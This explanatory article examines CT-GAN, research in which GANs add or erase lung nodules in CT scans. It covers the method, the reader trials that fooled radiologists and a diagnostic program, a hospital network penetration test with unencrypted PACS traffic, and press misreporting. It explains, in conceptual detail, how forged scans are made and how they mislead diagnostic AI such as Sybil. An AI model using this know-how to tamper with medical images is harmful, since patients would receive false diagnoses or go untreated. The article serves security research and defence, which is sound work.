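# CT-GAN: Yisroel Mirsky's research on AI tampering with medical scans

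## What is CT-GAN, and how does it alter a scan?

CT-GAN is a program that alters CT scans of the lungs. It can add nodules that look cancerous to a healthy person's scan, or erase real nodules from a sick person's. Four researchers in Israel built it to find out what an intruder in a hospital's network could do to a diagnosis. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) reported in *CT-GAN* that the altered scans deceived three radiologists and a cancer-detection program in most cases. The program is unrelated to CTGAN, which generates synthetic tables of data.

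Yisroel Mirsky, Tom Mahler and Yuval Elovici worked at Ben-Gurion University, and Ilan Shelef at Soroka University Medical Center in Beersheba. Mirsky received a doctorate from Ben-Gurion in 2018 and spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to the university's profile page, *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky*. Mirsky now has tenure at Ben-Gurion and heads its Offensive AI Research Lab, according to a speaker biography from BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin. Elovici heads Cyber@BGU, the university's cybersecurity centre, according to Americans for BGU's *Yuval Elovici bio* (2024). The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2019, revised it in April and June, and presented it in Santa Clara, California, in August at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security.

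### The scan and the attacker

A CT (computed tomography) scanner uses X-rays to image the body as a series of thin slices, which together form a three-dimensional picture. Each slice has 512 by 512 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and each voxel's value records how dense the tissue is to X-rays. Radiologists search chest scans for pulmonary nodules, small round masses in the lung. Most nodules under 8 mm across are harmless. Larger ones may be cancer, and a doctor who finds one will usually order a later scan to check for growth, which is a strong sign of cancer.

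The scanner sends its images in the standard DICOM format to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the network and server that receive, store and deliver scans. A radiologist opens the file at a workstation and writes a report, and the patient's doctor acts on the report. Both assume that the file accurately shows the patient's body. Someone who alters the voxels between the scan and the reading can therefore change the diagnosis.

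Mirsky and colleagues list nine possible goals for an attacker, from stealing a colleague's job to terrorism. A political opponent could add cancer to a candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws from the election. A patient could stage a car accident, add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan and claim the insurance. A company could sabotage a competitor's research, or a researcher could falsify their own. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand money for revealing which ones, and the hospital couldn't trust any scan in its archive until it paid. The worst use is removing a tumour from a scan, because the patient then gets no treatment and may die.

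These scenarios are all imagined, and they differ in how much scrutiny the forgery would face. An insurer might settle a claim based on one scan. A politician with suspected lung cancer would have more scans, and the attacker would have to alter those too, with a nodule of plausible size in the same place. Mirsky and his colleagues simulated a nodule's growth between scans, but left that feature out of the published model to keep it simple.

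The altered scan is a medical deepfake. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". It distinguishes deepfakes, which have to fool a person, from adversarial machine learning, which involves giving a program inputs that make it go wrong. CT-GAN fits both categories because the same altered file goes to the radiologist and to any diagnostic software the radiologist uses.

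### How a network learns to fill a gap

Nobody can write down a formula for "looks like a real nodule", so a programmer cannot simply instruct a neural network to produce one. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, got round the difficulty by letting a second network do the judging. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The whole arrangement fits in one line:

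$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many examples. The left-hand term is high when the discriminator gives real images $x$ a probability near 1, and the right-hand term is high when it gives generated images one near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the sum and adjusting the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity, and a discriminator that reaches its best at every step, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every image because it can't tell the two kinds apart. The proof doesn't cover networks of finite size.

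They also changed the formula slightly in practice. Early in training, the generator's images are so crude that the discriminator classifies them as fake with near certainty, and the right-hand term then gives the generator very little to learn from. It works better to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which raises the probability that the discriminator classifies its image as real. CT-GAN trains its generator this way.

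A plain GAN invents an image from nothing, which is of little use to someone who wants a nodule in a particular patient's left lung. CT-GAN uses a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive an image as context. Its model was pix2pix, a general framework for turning one image into another that Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, had published with its code. One of the uses they tried was in-painting, filling in a blanked-out part of a picture so that it fits what surrounds it. Write $x$ for a small block of a real scan and $x^*$ for the same block with its centre blanked out. The objective becomes:

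$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x^*, x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D(x^*, G(x^*)))]$$

The discriminator now receives the blanked block paired with either the true original or the generator's completion. Because it can compare the filling with its context, it rejects even a realistic nodule that doesn't fit its surroundings, which makes the generator's output usable in a real patient's scan.

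Isola and colleagues added a term, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert x - G(x^*)\rVert_1]$, which penalises the generator wherever its completion differs from the original, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty. On its own, this term produces blur, because the generator can keep the penalty low by filling a gap with a kind of average of the plausible completions. The adversarial part penalises blur because it looks fake. In their tests on street scenes, the adversarial part alone gave sharp pictures with some false detail, and the two together gave fewer flaws. The CT-GAN paper lists only the adversarial part in its training steps.

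### Two networks and 169 nodules

CT-GAN consists of two such GANs with the same architecture but different training data. The injection network was trained on blocks of lung that each contained a nodule between 10 and 16 mm across, and the removal network on blocks with a benign speck smaller than 3 mm. Neither network has a built-in concept of cancer or a setting that turns it on. During training, every gap the injection network had to fill had originally contained a large nodule, so it learned to fill any gap with one, even in healthy lung. The removal network was trained only on gaps that had contained ordinary tissue and a tiny speck, so it fills a gap with ordinary tissue even where there used to be a tumour.

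The training data were free to download. Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, had selected 888 good-quality chest scans from a public American database of 1,018 for a nodule-detection competition. Four radiologists had marked each scan. Of the 2,290 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one radiologist marked, the competition's list included the 1,186 that at least three agreed on. The list excluded nodules under 3 mm because screening programmes disregard them.

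Mirsky and colleagues trained the injection network on the 169 nodules that measured 10 to 16 mm. They chose these by size, not by a confirmed diagnosis, so the network learned to add large nodules that would worry a radiologist but were not necessarily cancerous. For the removal network, they took scans in which radiologists had found no nodules, used a detection program to locate harmless specks, and picked 867 of the specks at random.

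A deep network needs far more than 169 examples, so the researchers made 66 altered copies of each block, of which 3 were mirrored, 4 slightly shifted and 59 rotated. With the originals included, the injection set grew to 169 × 67 = 11,323 samples and the removal set to 867 × 67 = 58,089. Rotating a nodule doesn't create a new one, so the variety in what the injection network can produce still comes from 169 growths. The generator that learned from them has 162.6 million adjustable parameters. Each network took 26 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card, so neither the data nor the hardware would have kept an attacker from doing the same.

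CT-GAN can alter a large scan on a modest machine because it processes only small blocks. A lung scan of 512 × 512 × 600 has about 157 million voxels, and Mirsky and his colleagues estimated that the best GANs of the time could handle about 2 million pixels. CT-GAN's networks work on a cube of 32 voxels a side, or 32,768 voxels, which is 1/4,800 of the scan. The generator fills in only the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, an eighth of the cube, and uses the rest as context. A single false nodule therefore replaces about one voxel in 38,000. The rest of the scan still shows the patient's own body and will match their earlier scans.

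### Cutting out, filling and putting back

The program first selects a location in the lung and cuts out a block around it. Scanners differ in the spacing of their slices, so it rescales the block to even proportions to keep nodules from appearing stretched or squashed. It adjusts the contrast to bring out faint structures, blanks the centre of the block, and uses the injection or removal network to fill the gap. Then it undoes the earlier adjustments in reverse order, blends the block with the original tissue and puts it back. To remove cancer from a scan, it repeats these steps until no nodule larger than 3 mm is left.

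One main reason CT-GAN's changes look real is that its generator has learned to continue the structures that enter the gap from the surrounding scan. Lung tumours are usually attached to the lung wall, the airways or other nearby structures, and a radiologist would likely notice an airway that stopped abruptly at the edge of a nodule. A simpler program that pasted ready-made nodules into scans left severed airways and visible edges, and its results did not fool a radiologist.

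CT-GAN also has to match the scan's noise, a fine grain that appears in every CT image and varies from scanner to scanner. Rescaling smooths this grain away, which would leave a suspiciously clean patch in the lung. CT-GAN therefore measures the grain in the original block and adds a matching amount to the altered one. It blends in the new material most strongly at the centre and fades it outwards, so that no seam is visible.

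The alteration takes milliseconds, and no person has to touch the image at any stage. Mirsky and colleagues stressed this when comparing their method with ordinary photo editing. An artist with Photoshop could in principle forge a tumour, but would need access to the file and enough time to make the forgery consistent across dozens of slices. Many hospital imaging networks have no direct internet connection, and a radiologist may read a scan minutes after it is made. Malware carrying the trained neural networks could work under those conditions. Mirsky and colleagues also used the same architecture to add brain tumours to MRI scans of healthy heads, but for these they published only sample images and no test with radiologists.

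### Was it the first?

Mirsky and his colleagues wrote that nobody had shown how an attacker could alter a three-dimensional medical image realistically and automatically, and that they were the first to use GANs to add and remove lung cancer in full-size CT scans. They cited a count of more than 100 papers on GANs in medical imaging since 2016. Most of that work had a harmless aim. Privacy law makes patient scans hard to obtain, and synthetic ones can help train software and students.

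One of the papers they discussed, *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?* (Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues, 2017), describes a rather similar test. The researchers generated lung nodules, showed them to two radiologists in grids of 36, and asked which were real. At least one fake passed as real in 67 per cent of the relevant grids for one reader and in all of them for the other. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a grid counts as a success even if only one fake gets through. The reader who did worse also accepted 94 per cent of the genuine nodules, which suggests a general readiness to call things real. More importantly, the fakes were flat images of 56 by 56 pixels with no surrounding anatomy, so nobody could have put one into a patient's scan.

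The claim is weaker against two papers that Mirsky and colleagues did not cite. At the US National Institutes of Health, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *CT-Realistic Lung Nodule Simulation from 3D Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already trained a three-dimensional conditional GAN to fill an erased region with a nodule that fits the tissue around it. They used the same public database and pasted the results back into its scans. This is essentially CT-GAN's injection step, and it appeared seven months before the first version of the CT-GAN paper. They wanted training material for a program that traces the outline of the lungs and tended to fail where a nodule touches the edge. The added examples raised the program's overlap with the correct outline from 0.964 to 0.989, where 1 is perfect. They did not remove nodules or test radiologists. In *Class-Aware Adversarial Lung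 Nodule Synthesis in CT Images* (December 2018), Yang, Liu and colleagues also let the user choose whether the in-painted nodule should look benign or malignant, again to improve diagnostic software.

The idea of an attack had also been published. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) altered breast X-rays so that healthy women appeared to have cancer and cancers disappeared. They named a political candidate as a possible target. They used CycleGAN, a relative of pix2pix that converts whole images from one category to another and back. At 256 by 256 pixels, the alterations markedly worsened the diagnoses of only one of three radiologists, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. At roughly three times as many pixels, all three were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they could now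 reliably identify the altered images by a grid-like pattern, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97 (1.0 is perfect separation of two classes and 0.5 is guessing). Real mammograms have about a hundred times the resolution of the images in these experiments, and Becker and colleagues concluded that the threat was not yet imminent.

CT-GAN overcame that obstacle within months, largely by switching to in-painting. Mirsky and colleagues had tried CycleGAN too and found that it could not add realistic cancer to three-dimensional samples. In-painting changes only a small region and leaves the rest of the image untouched at full resolution, so a telltale pattern can spoil far less of it.

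The broad claim that CT-GAN introduced GAN-made nodules into CT scans therefore does not hold, and the idea of maliciously tampering with medical images was not new either. CT-GAN was new in combining injection and removal in three dimensions, at the full resolution of a clinical scan, in an automated process. The evaluation was also new, because radiologists read complete scans, as they would at work, and the team tested the attack route into a working hospital.

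*Auditing Sybil* (2026), a study that uses generated nodules to probe an AI model for predicting lung cancer risk, describes a shift since CT-GAN "almost entirely" from GANs to diffusion models. These build an image by removing noise in many small steps. The study also presents a method that removes nodules or transplants an existing one to a new place. Unlike CT-GAN, this method trains on scans that no radiologist has marked. *CTForensics* (2026) surveys several methods, including one that adapts Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to add or remove signs of a tumour. Radiologists can still spot some of the newer fakes. In a test for *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a radiologist sorted 100 close-up images of nodules into real and synthetic. The radiologist correctly identified 30 of the 50 synthetic images and mistook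 the other 20 for real.

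## Did the altered scans deceive radiologists and diagnostic software?

Radiologists who did not know about the tampering accepted almost every false nodule as real and missed about nine in ten of the patients whose nodules CT-GAN had erased. Mirsky and colleagues tested three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years' experience, and the program that won the 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar competition for software that diagnoses lung cancer. The radiologists took part in a blind trial and then in an open trial, where they knew that scans had been altered.

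### The blind trial

Each radiologist diagnosed 80 complete scans and spent about ten minutes on each. CT-GAN had added one to four nodules to 30 of the scans and erased every nodule from another 30. The remaining 20 were authentic, 10 with cancer and 10 without. "Cancer" here means a large nodule, as in the training data, not a confirmed diagnosis. The added nodules averaged 14.4 mm across.

| Reader | Injected scans read as cancer (of 30) | Removal scans read as healthy (of 30) | Authentic cancers recognised (of 10) | Authentic healthy scans read as healthy (of 10) |
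|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 | 27 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Program | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |

The authentic scans were few, but they serve as a control. The radiologists called every healthy patient healthy and recognised the real cancers in 29 of 30 readings. They were neither careless nor prone to overdiagnosing cancer, so the alterations must account for nearly all of the wrong diagnoses.

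The radiologists' consensus was that a third of the injected nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them called for follow-up. They rated nearly all the patients with injected nodules as at risk if left untreated, and the more experienced radiologists gave higher malignancy ratings. When Mirsky and colleagues asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, only the radiologist with 5 years' experience mentioned something, a patch of noise where CT-GAN had erased a nodule.

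### What the percentages count

The paper contains two sets of success rates. The results section gives 99.2 per cent for injection and 95.8 per cent for removal in the blind trial, and 70 and 90 per cent in the open trial. Elsewhere, the paper gives 99 and 94 per cent for the blind trial and 60 and 87 per cent for the open trial.

The two sets of figures appear to differ because the higher one counts the program as a fourth reader. The lower set fits the three radiologists alone (89 of 90 readings, 85 of 90, 9 of 15 and 13 of 15). The higher set fits the same readings plus the program's, if the program got every altered scan wrong (119 of 120, 115 of 120, 14 of 20 and 18 of 20). Mirsky and colleagues certainly averaged over all four readers once, when they reported that the readers recognised 97.5 per cent of the authentic cancer patients, which is 39 of 40. The lower set is the right one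 for the open trial, because nobody can warn a program about tampering.

The paper's table does not match its headline figures for missed removals, which are 94 per cent for the radiologists and 100 per cent for the program. In the table, the radiologists missed 81 of the 90 removals, or 90 per cent, rather than 85, and the program found cancer in 4 of the 30 removal patients. Counting individual nodules instead of patients does not reproduce the headline figures either, since the radiologists then missed 174 of 183, or 95 per cent. The results section does not explain the difference. The conclusion of an early version repeats the 94 and 100 per cent, while the revised paper's conclusion gives no percentages. The table's counts seem more reliable because each row adds up to the right number of scans. The main finding still holds with these counts, because the radiologists and the program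 together missed cancer in 1 of 40 readings of authentic cancer patients and 107 of 120 readings of removal patients.

### When the radiologists knew

For the open trial, Mirsky and colleagues explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans: 5 with injected nodules, 5 with nodules removed, and 10 authentic scans, of which 5 showed cancer and 5 did not. The radiologists had to sort the nodules they saw into real and fake, point out where a nodule had been erased, and rate their confidence.

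The warning helped the radiologists spot injected cancers, which they now accepted as real in 60 per cent of readings instead of 99. The radiologist with 5 years' experience worked out a pattern that identified several of them. Mirsky and colleagues took this as a sign that training could weaken part of the attack. But the 60 per cent figure represents 9 of 15 readings, from only five altered scans. Even if the readings were independent, which they aren't, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 80 per cent.

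The warning hardly helped the radiologists detect removals. Eleven nodules had been removed from the five removal scans. One radiologist located two of them, and the other two radiologists located none. Together the three reported seven removals, but five were in places where there had never been a nodule. This may be because a reader who suspects an injection has a particular object to examine, whereas a successful removal leaves ordinary-looking lung, with no sign of where to start.

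The false alarms matter because CT-GAN had altered half of the scans in this trial, whereas in a working hospital the share would be tiny and nearly every alarm would be false. The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues concluded that a radiologist with doubts might well keep quiet about them.

Mirsky and his colleagues also tested whether the neural network fooled radiologists better than a simpler cut-and-paste program. They showed 10 real nodules and 10 pasted ones to one radiologist who knew about the attack. The radiologist caught all 10 pasted nodules but also called 3 of the real ones fake, an accuracy of 85 per cent (17 of 20). The fair comparison is with CT-GAN's open trial, in which the radiologists also knew about the attack and told real nodules from fake with 61 per cent accuracy. CT-GAN's nodules got past radiologists 99 per cent of the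 time in the blind trial, but those radiologists didn't know about the attack. CT-GAN still did better than the simpler program in the fair comparison, but by a smaller margin, and only one radiologist judged the pasted nodules.

### Three readers and one database

Mirsky and colleagues argued that they did not need more radiologists because the three agreed so closely. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But kappa measures how similarly these three read these scans, not whether other radiologists would read them the same way. If one radiologist in five could spot CT-GAN's work, three picked at random would include none of them about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and those three would still agree closely. Agreement was also easy because most of the scans showed either a conspicuous nodule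 or none. The three differed a good deal on the harder job of finding the tampering.

The radiologists had no patient histories or earlier scans, either of which could expose a forgery, for example by showing that a nodule had disappeared without treatment. But the trial was harder on CT-GAN than ordinary practice in one way, because the radiologists' only task was to find nodules.

The test scans came from the same public database as the training scans, so some scans may have been used for both. Any overlap matters less than it might seem, because the injection network trained on scans with nodules but altered healthy scans in the trials, while the removal network did the reverse. Neither network was likely to be filling a patch of lung it had already seen. The trials do not show how well CT-GAN would perform on scans from hospitals and machines not represented in the database.

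### Later tests with more readers

Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and colleagues published a larger test in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. ChatGPT made some of the fakes, and RoentGen, a diffusion model trained on chest X-rays, made the rest.

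In the first phase, the radiologists rated image quality and made diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41 per cent) noticed that some images were AI-generated, while the other ten went through 77 fakes without remarking on any of them. Once they knew the purpose, their average accuracy was 75 per cent on the ChatGPT images and 70 per cent on RoentGen's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58 to 92 per cent and were unrelated to years of experience.

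These percentages aren't directly comparable with CT-GAN's. Tordjman's fakes were two-dimensional, entirely synthetic X-rays with faults throughout. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists overly smooth bones, uniform grain and unnatural soft tissue among the signs that readers reported. CT-GAN leaves nearly all of the scan authentic and matches its grain, so a reader has far fewer clues. One of Tordjman's results is still relevant to CT-GAN. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on real and fake images alike, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent-care medicine, so they usually identified the condition shown in a fake even though no patient had it.

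In a July 2026 test closer to CT-GAN, reported in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image generators to produce X-rays of diseased chests, either from a written description alone or by adding the disease to a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists judged whether each image was real. They caught 56 per cent of the images made from text and 34 per cent of those made from a real X-ray, and wrongly called 8 per cent of authentic images fake. Keeping a real patient's anatomy thus made the forgery harder to spot, although the generators still redrew the whole picture, which CT-GAN does not do.

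Wang's figures also show how much a small panel can mislead. One radiologist caught 146 of the 320 X-rays that one generator had made from healthy ones, while another caught 15. Agreement on these X-rays was poor (kappa 0.13). A study with three radiologists like the second would have found the fakes almost undetectable. When the readers saw the fakes they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, they picked out the fake about four times in five, but hospitals rarely have such a pair to compare.

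The nearest recent evidence on removals from CT scans is a small check in *Auditing Sybil*. Two radiologists examined 40 small cubes of lung, half showing real healthy tissue and half showing places where a diffusion model had replaced a nodule. They were right 57 per cent of the time, statistically no better than guessing, and leaned towards answering "real". They saw the cubes without the rest of the scan, so the result applies to the texture of the generated tissue, not to diagnosis from a full scan. Still, like CT-GAN's open trial, it suggests that knowing removals are present does not enable a radiologist to find them.

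### What a false scan does to diagnostic AI

Security researchers usually worry about a different attack on diagnostic software, the adversarial example, in which the attacker changes the file, often too slightly for a person to notice. The scan still shows a healthy lung, as a radiologist would see, but the program reports cancer because the change exploits an error that a better model might not make.

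CT-GAN's injections don't exploit such an error, because the altered scan really does show a nodule and a program that reports it has read the image correctly. The diagnosis is false because the image doesn't accurately show the patient's body. Greater accuracy on genuine scans therefore doesn't protect against injections, and a more sensitive program will report the false nodule more reliably. Nor does greater accuracy help with a clean removal, since there is nothing left to find. It can help only when the forgery is flawed. In one removal, for example, CT-GAN added so much noise that the result looked like ground-glass cancer, a hazy kind of tumour.

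Researchers have also tested newer programs on altered scans, though mostly to study how the programs arrive at their predictions. Sybil, a leading example, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one CT scan. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that Sybil performed well on screening data from hospitals in the United States and Taiwan, and that its code is free online. *Auditing Sybil* lists several validation studies, some of them prospective, and treats clinical deployment as still to come. The hope is that such programs will relieve radiologists of some screening work.

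The auditors erased nodules from scans or transplanted them in, and measured how Sybil's score changed. The score was roughly a baseline for the rest of the scan plus a contribution from each nodule and adjustments for pairs of nodules. Sybil often distinguished malignant nodules from benign ones much as an expert would. These results are reassuring for doctors, but they also mean that an attacker can move the score in a predictable direction by adding or erasing a nodule, and anyone can test such changes beforehand on the free copy of Sybil. The audit also found faults, including a dependence on where in the lung a nodule sits and a sensitivity to irrelevant artefacts. Better training could fix these, but Sybil would still respond to a convincing false nodule.

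X-ray software has undergone similar tests. The tool *RoentMod* adds diseases to real chest X-rays to check whether diagnostic models rely on misleading shortcuts. The 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites M3DSynth, a collection of 8,577 forged lung CT scans, with nodules added or removed, that misled automated diagnosis systems.

An AI second reader adds very little protection against an altered scan, because it receives the same file as the radiologist and so has the same reason to be wrong. With genuine scans, a second reader is a sound idea. If a radiologist and a program each miss one cancer in ten, and for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same cancer only once in a hundred.

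In the blind trial, at least 29 of the 30 scans with injected cancers deceived all four readers (three radiologists and a prize-winning diagnostic program). The readers made only 13 correct detections between them on the 30 scans with cancers removed, so at least 17 of those patients would have received a clean result from all four. A fifth reader of the same files would probably not have helped many of them, but a new scan might have, or an earlier one from an archive the attacker had not reached.

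## What did the hospital test show, and how did the press and authorities respond?

The test showed that an outsider could walk into a hospital's radiology department, connect a device to its network in 30 seconds, and read scans and staff passwords that crossed the network unencrypted. It did not produce a false diagnosis. The radiologists whom CT-GAN deceived were reading altered scans from a public database in a separate experiment, and Mirsky and colleagues do not report that any altered scan of a hospital patient reached a doctor. Some press coverage conflated the two experiments.

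### A night in the radiology department

The penetration test took place in Israel with the hospital's permission. The staff did not know how or when it would happen, according to the journalist Kim Zetter (2019), who first reported the story in the Washington Post. In a podcast interview, CyberWire's *Deep Learning threatens 3D medical imaging integrity* (2019), Mirsky said he went in at night when the cleaners opened the doors, walked past doctors who asked him no questions, and connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the rest of the PACS network.

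The team scanned a medical dummy, and the device captured the images in readable form. Within 10 minutes it had also collected the passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff (in the interview, Mirsky said it took about three minutes). The passwords are arguably the more serious finding, because someone with a doctor's password can log in as that doctor, while the device could read only the data that passed its own point in the network.

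The test covered one hospital on one night, so the evidence that other hospitals are similar comes from what people in the industry told the researchers. The company that supplied the hospital's PACS software had more than 2,000 installations worldwide. It confirmed to Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals do not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice", and the researchers also learned that some systems cannot encrypt. Mirsky told CyberWire that the main obstacle is compatibility. If one old component can't handle encryption, the hospital leaves it off for everything that has to communicate with that component. Zetter reported that one Israeli hospital network the team examined had tried to encrypt its images but had set the encryption up wrongly, so the images were still sent unencrypted.

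Mirsky gave hospitals some credit for keeping patients and visitors away from the cabling, and said nobody can simply plug into a wall. But hospitals rely on that physical boundary, so an intruder who gets past it faces few other defenses.

### Did the team manipulate scans in the hospital?

In the abstract on the USENIX website, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that they "intercepted and manipulated CT scans in an active hospital network". Their account of the test describes intercepting the dummy's scan, but it presents no altered version of that scan and no doctor's reading of one. An early version of the abstract mentioned only demonstrating a way to attack an active CT scanner.

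The researchers also released a video that, according to C4ISRNET's *With malware and access hackers can hide tumors in CT scans* (2019), shows a single growth added to a scan, 472 growths added to a scan, and a growth erased. Healthcare in Europe printed a still of the lung with the 472 false nodules. Neither outlet reports that these scans passed through the hospital's PACS after they were altered, or that anyone at the hospital made a diagnosis from them.

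The missing step is probably small technically, because a device placed between the scanner and the archive can change unencrypted data as well as read it, and CT-GAN runs in milliseconds. Mirsky and colleagues also cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who had shown that an attacker could view and modify a patient's three-dimensional images through a PACS web portal. What would happen next in a working department is much less certain. For instance, the workstation that controls the scanner might still hold the original images, and a technician who had seen them there could notice that the radiologist's report described something else. Neither the hospital test nor the reader trials covered this kind of chance discovery.

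### The story in the Washington Post

Zetter's article appeared on 3 April 2019, four months before the USENIX presentation, and Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses* reproduces it in full. The article opens with Hillary Clinton, who stumbled and coughed in public during the 2016 presidential campaign. To quell rumours about her health, her doctor disclosed that a CT scan of her lungs had shown only pneumonia. Zetter asked what would have happened if malware had added false nodules to that scan, which illustrates the paper's scenario of a sabotaged candidate.

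The Post later corrected its article to say that the hospital encrypted nothing that crossed its network. The first version had said that the hospital encrypted the part of each file that holds the patient's name and medical number. The correction makes the finding worse, because malware that can read names can be set to alter only one particular patient's scans.

Nancy Boniel, a radiologist in Canada who had taken part in the reader trials, told Zetter she was "quite shocked" and felt as if someone had pulled the carpet out from under her. Fotios Chantzis, a security engineer at the Mayo Clinic, confirmed to Zetter that the attack was possible and that PACS networks generally lack encryption. He said many hospitals still assume that outsiders cannot reach their internal network. Chantzis had no part in the study, so his confirmation carries some weight, though it was an expert's judgement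 rather than a second test.

Suzanne Schwartz, who led some of the work on securing medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expressed concern about the findings. But she said many hospitals cannot afford more secure equipment, or have 20-year-old infrastructure that does not support newer technology. She said the solution would have to go "well beyond devices" to the networks. This is awkward for a regulator of devices, since even a secure scanner can send its images over a hospital's insecure network. Mirsky told CyberWire later that month that he was in contact with an FDA official and helping the agency. Neither account mentions a formal warning or a new requirement.

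### Where the coverage went beyond the evidence

The most common exaggeration concerned MRI. BBC News' *Computer virus alters cancer scan images* reported that the program had convincingly added growths to lung images from both MRI and CT machines. The team had published only a few sample MRI images, all of brains. Healthcare Innovation's *Cyber Attackers Could Add Fake Cancerous Nodules to Medical Imaging Scans* (2019) repeated the Post's reference to "CT or MRI scans".

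The BBC also wrote that the malware had altered 70 images and fooled radiologists into believing that patients had cancer. In half of those scans, CT-GAN had instead erased nodules to hide cancer. The word "virus" in the headlines was misleading too, since CT-GAN alters images and does not copy itself. The paper explains how malware could carry it, but Mirsky's team did not build a virus that spreads through hospitals.

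Two other errors concern the reader trials. AuntMinnie's *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT* (2019), written for readers in radiology, stated that the forewarned radiologists identified 40 per cent of the altered scans. That figure applies only to scans with added nodules, and they did much worse on scans with nodules removed. Zetter described the diagnostic program as a tool that radiologists often use to confirm their diagnoses, but it was actually the winner of a public competition.

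C4ISRNET, which covers military technology, made the most consequential mistake by treating the two experiments as one. It reported that the researchers had "fooled the experts" in a demonstration staged with a hospital's permission, which would lead readers to conclude that doctors in a working hospital had diagnosed a cancer that did not exist. The article did list the attack's practical requirements and noted that each gave a hospital a chance to stop it.

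Some of this came from Ben-Gurion University's press release, which quoted Mirsky as saying that an attacker could realistically add or remove conditions in "CT and MRI scans". The release also stated that the team "intercepted every scan taken by a CT scanner", whereas the paper describes the scan of a dummy. The device could have intercepted every scan, and the release may have presented that capability as something that happened. HSToday's *Hackers Dupe Radiologists and AI Software by Manipulating Lung Cancer Scans* reprinted the claim. Health Data Management's *Researchers confirm hackers could tinker with medical images* repeated "intercepted and manipulated" from the paper's abstract as established fact.

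In *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) doubted that the medical device industry had "thought at all about data integrity and authentication issues", and expected many more demonstrations of this kind. His criticism is a little too sweeping, because the DICOM standard had included digital signatures for years, as a reader pointed out below the post. The people who wrote the standard had thought about tampering, but manufacturers and hospitals had mostly not acted on it.

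### Would a false scan lead to a wrong treatment?

Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Zetter that doctors take several steps between a suspicious scan and surgery, radiation or chemotherapy. A false nodule alone would therefore be unlikely to lead to cancer treatment for a healthy person. Dameff still expected harm from the distress of being told one may have cancer and from the consequences for insurance.

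A lung biopsy is invasive and may itself do damage, and the patient would probably have to undergo it before anyone discovered that the nodule was not there.

Mirsky and colleagues also replied that fear and follow-up scans can be enough for an attacker. In their table of motives, the intended effect of an attack on an election is to change the course of the victim's life, and physical injury is only a side effect. Dameff's safeguards protect patients from physical injury much better than from harm that depends on timing, because a candidate who withdraws in October and learns in December that the nodule was false has still lost the election.

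They also work mainly against injections, because a positive scan leads to further tests, while a patient whose tumour is missing from the scan goes home. The same reader of Schneier's post argued that such a patient would still have symptoms and so would probably have other tests, though perhaps after a harmful delay. That is reasonable for someone who came to the hospital because they were ill, but it hardly applies to people in a screening programme, who are scanned because lung cancer can grow for a long time before it causes symptoms.

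Zetter noted that an intruder who stays in the network could also tamper with later scans to make a tumour seem to spread or shrink. A second scan at another hospital would therefore be a much better check than one on the same network.

### Imaging servers on the open internet

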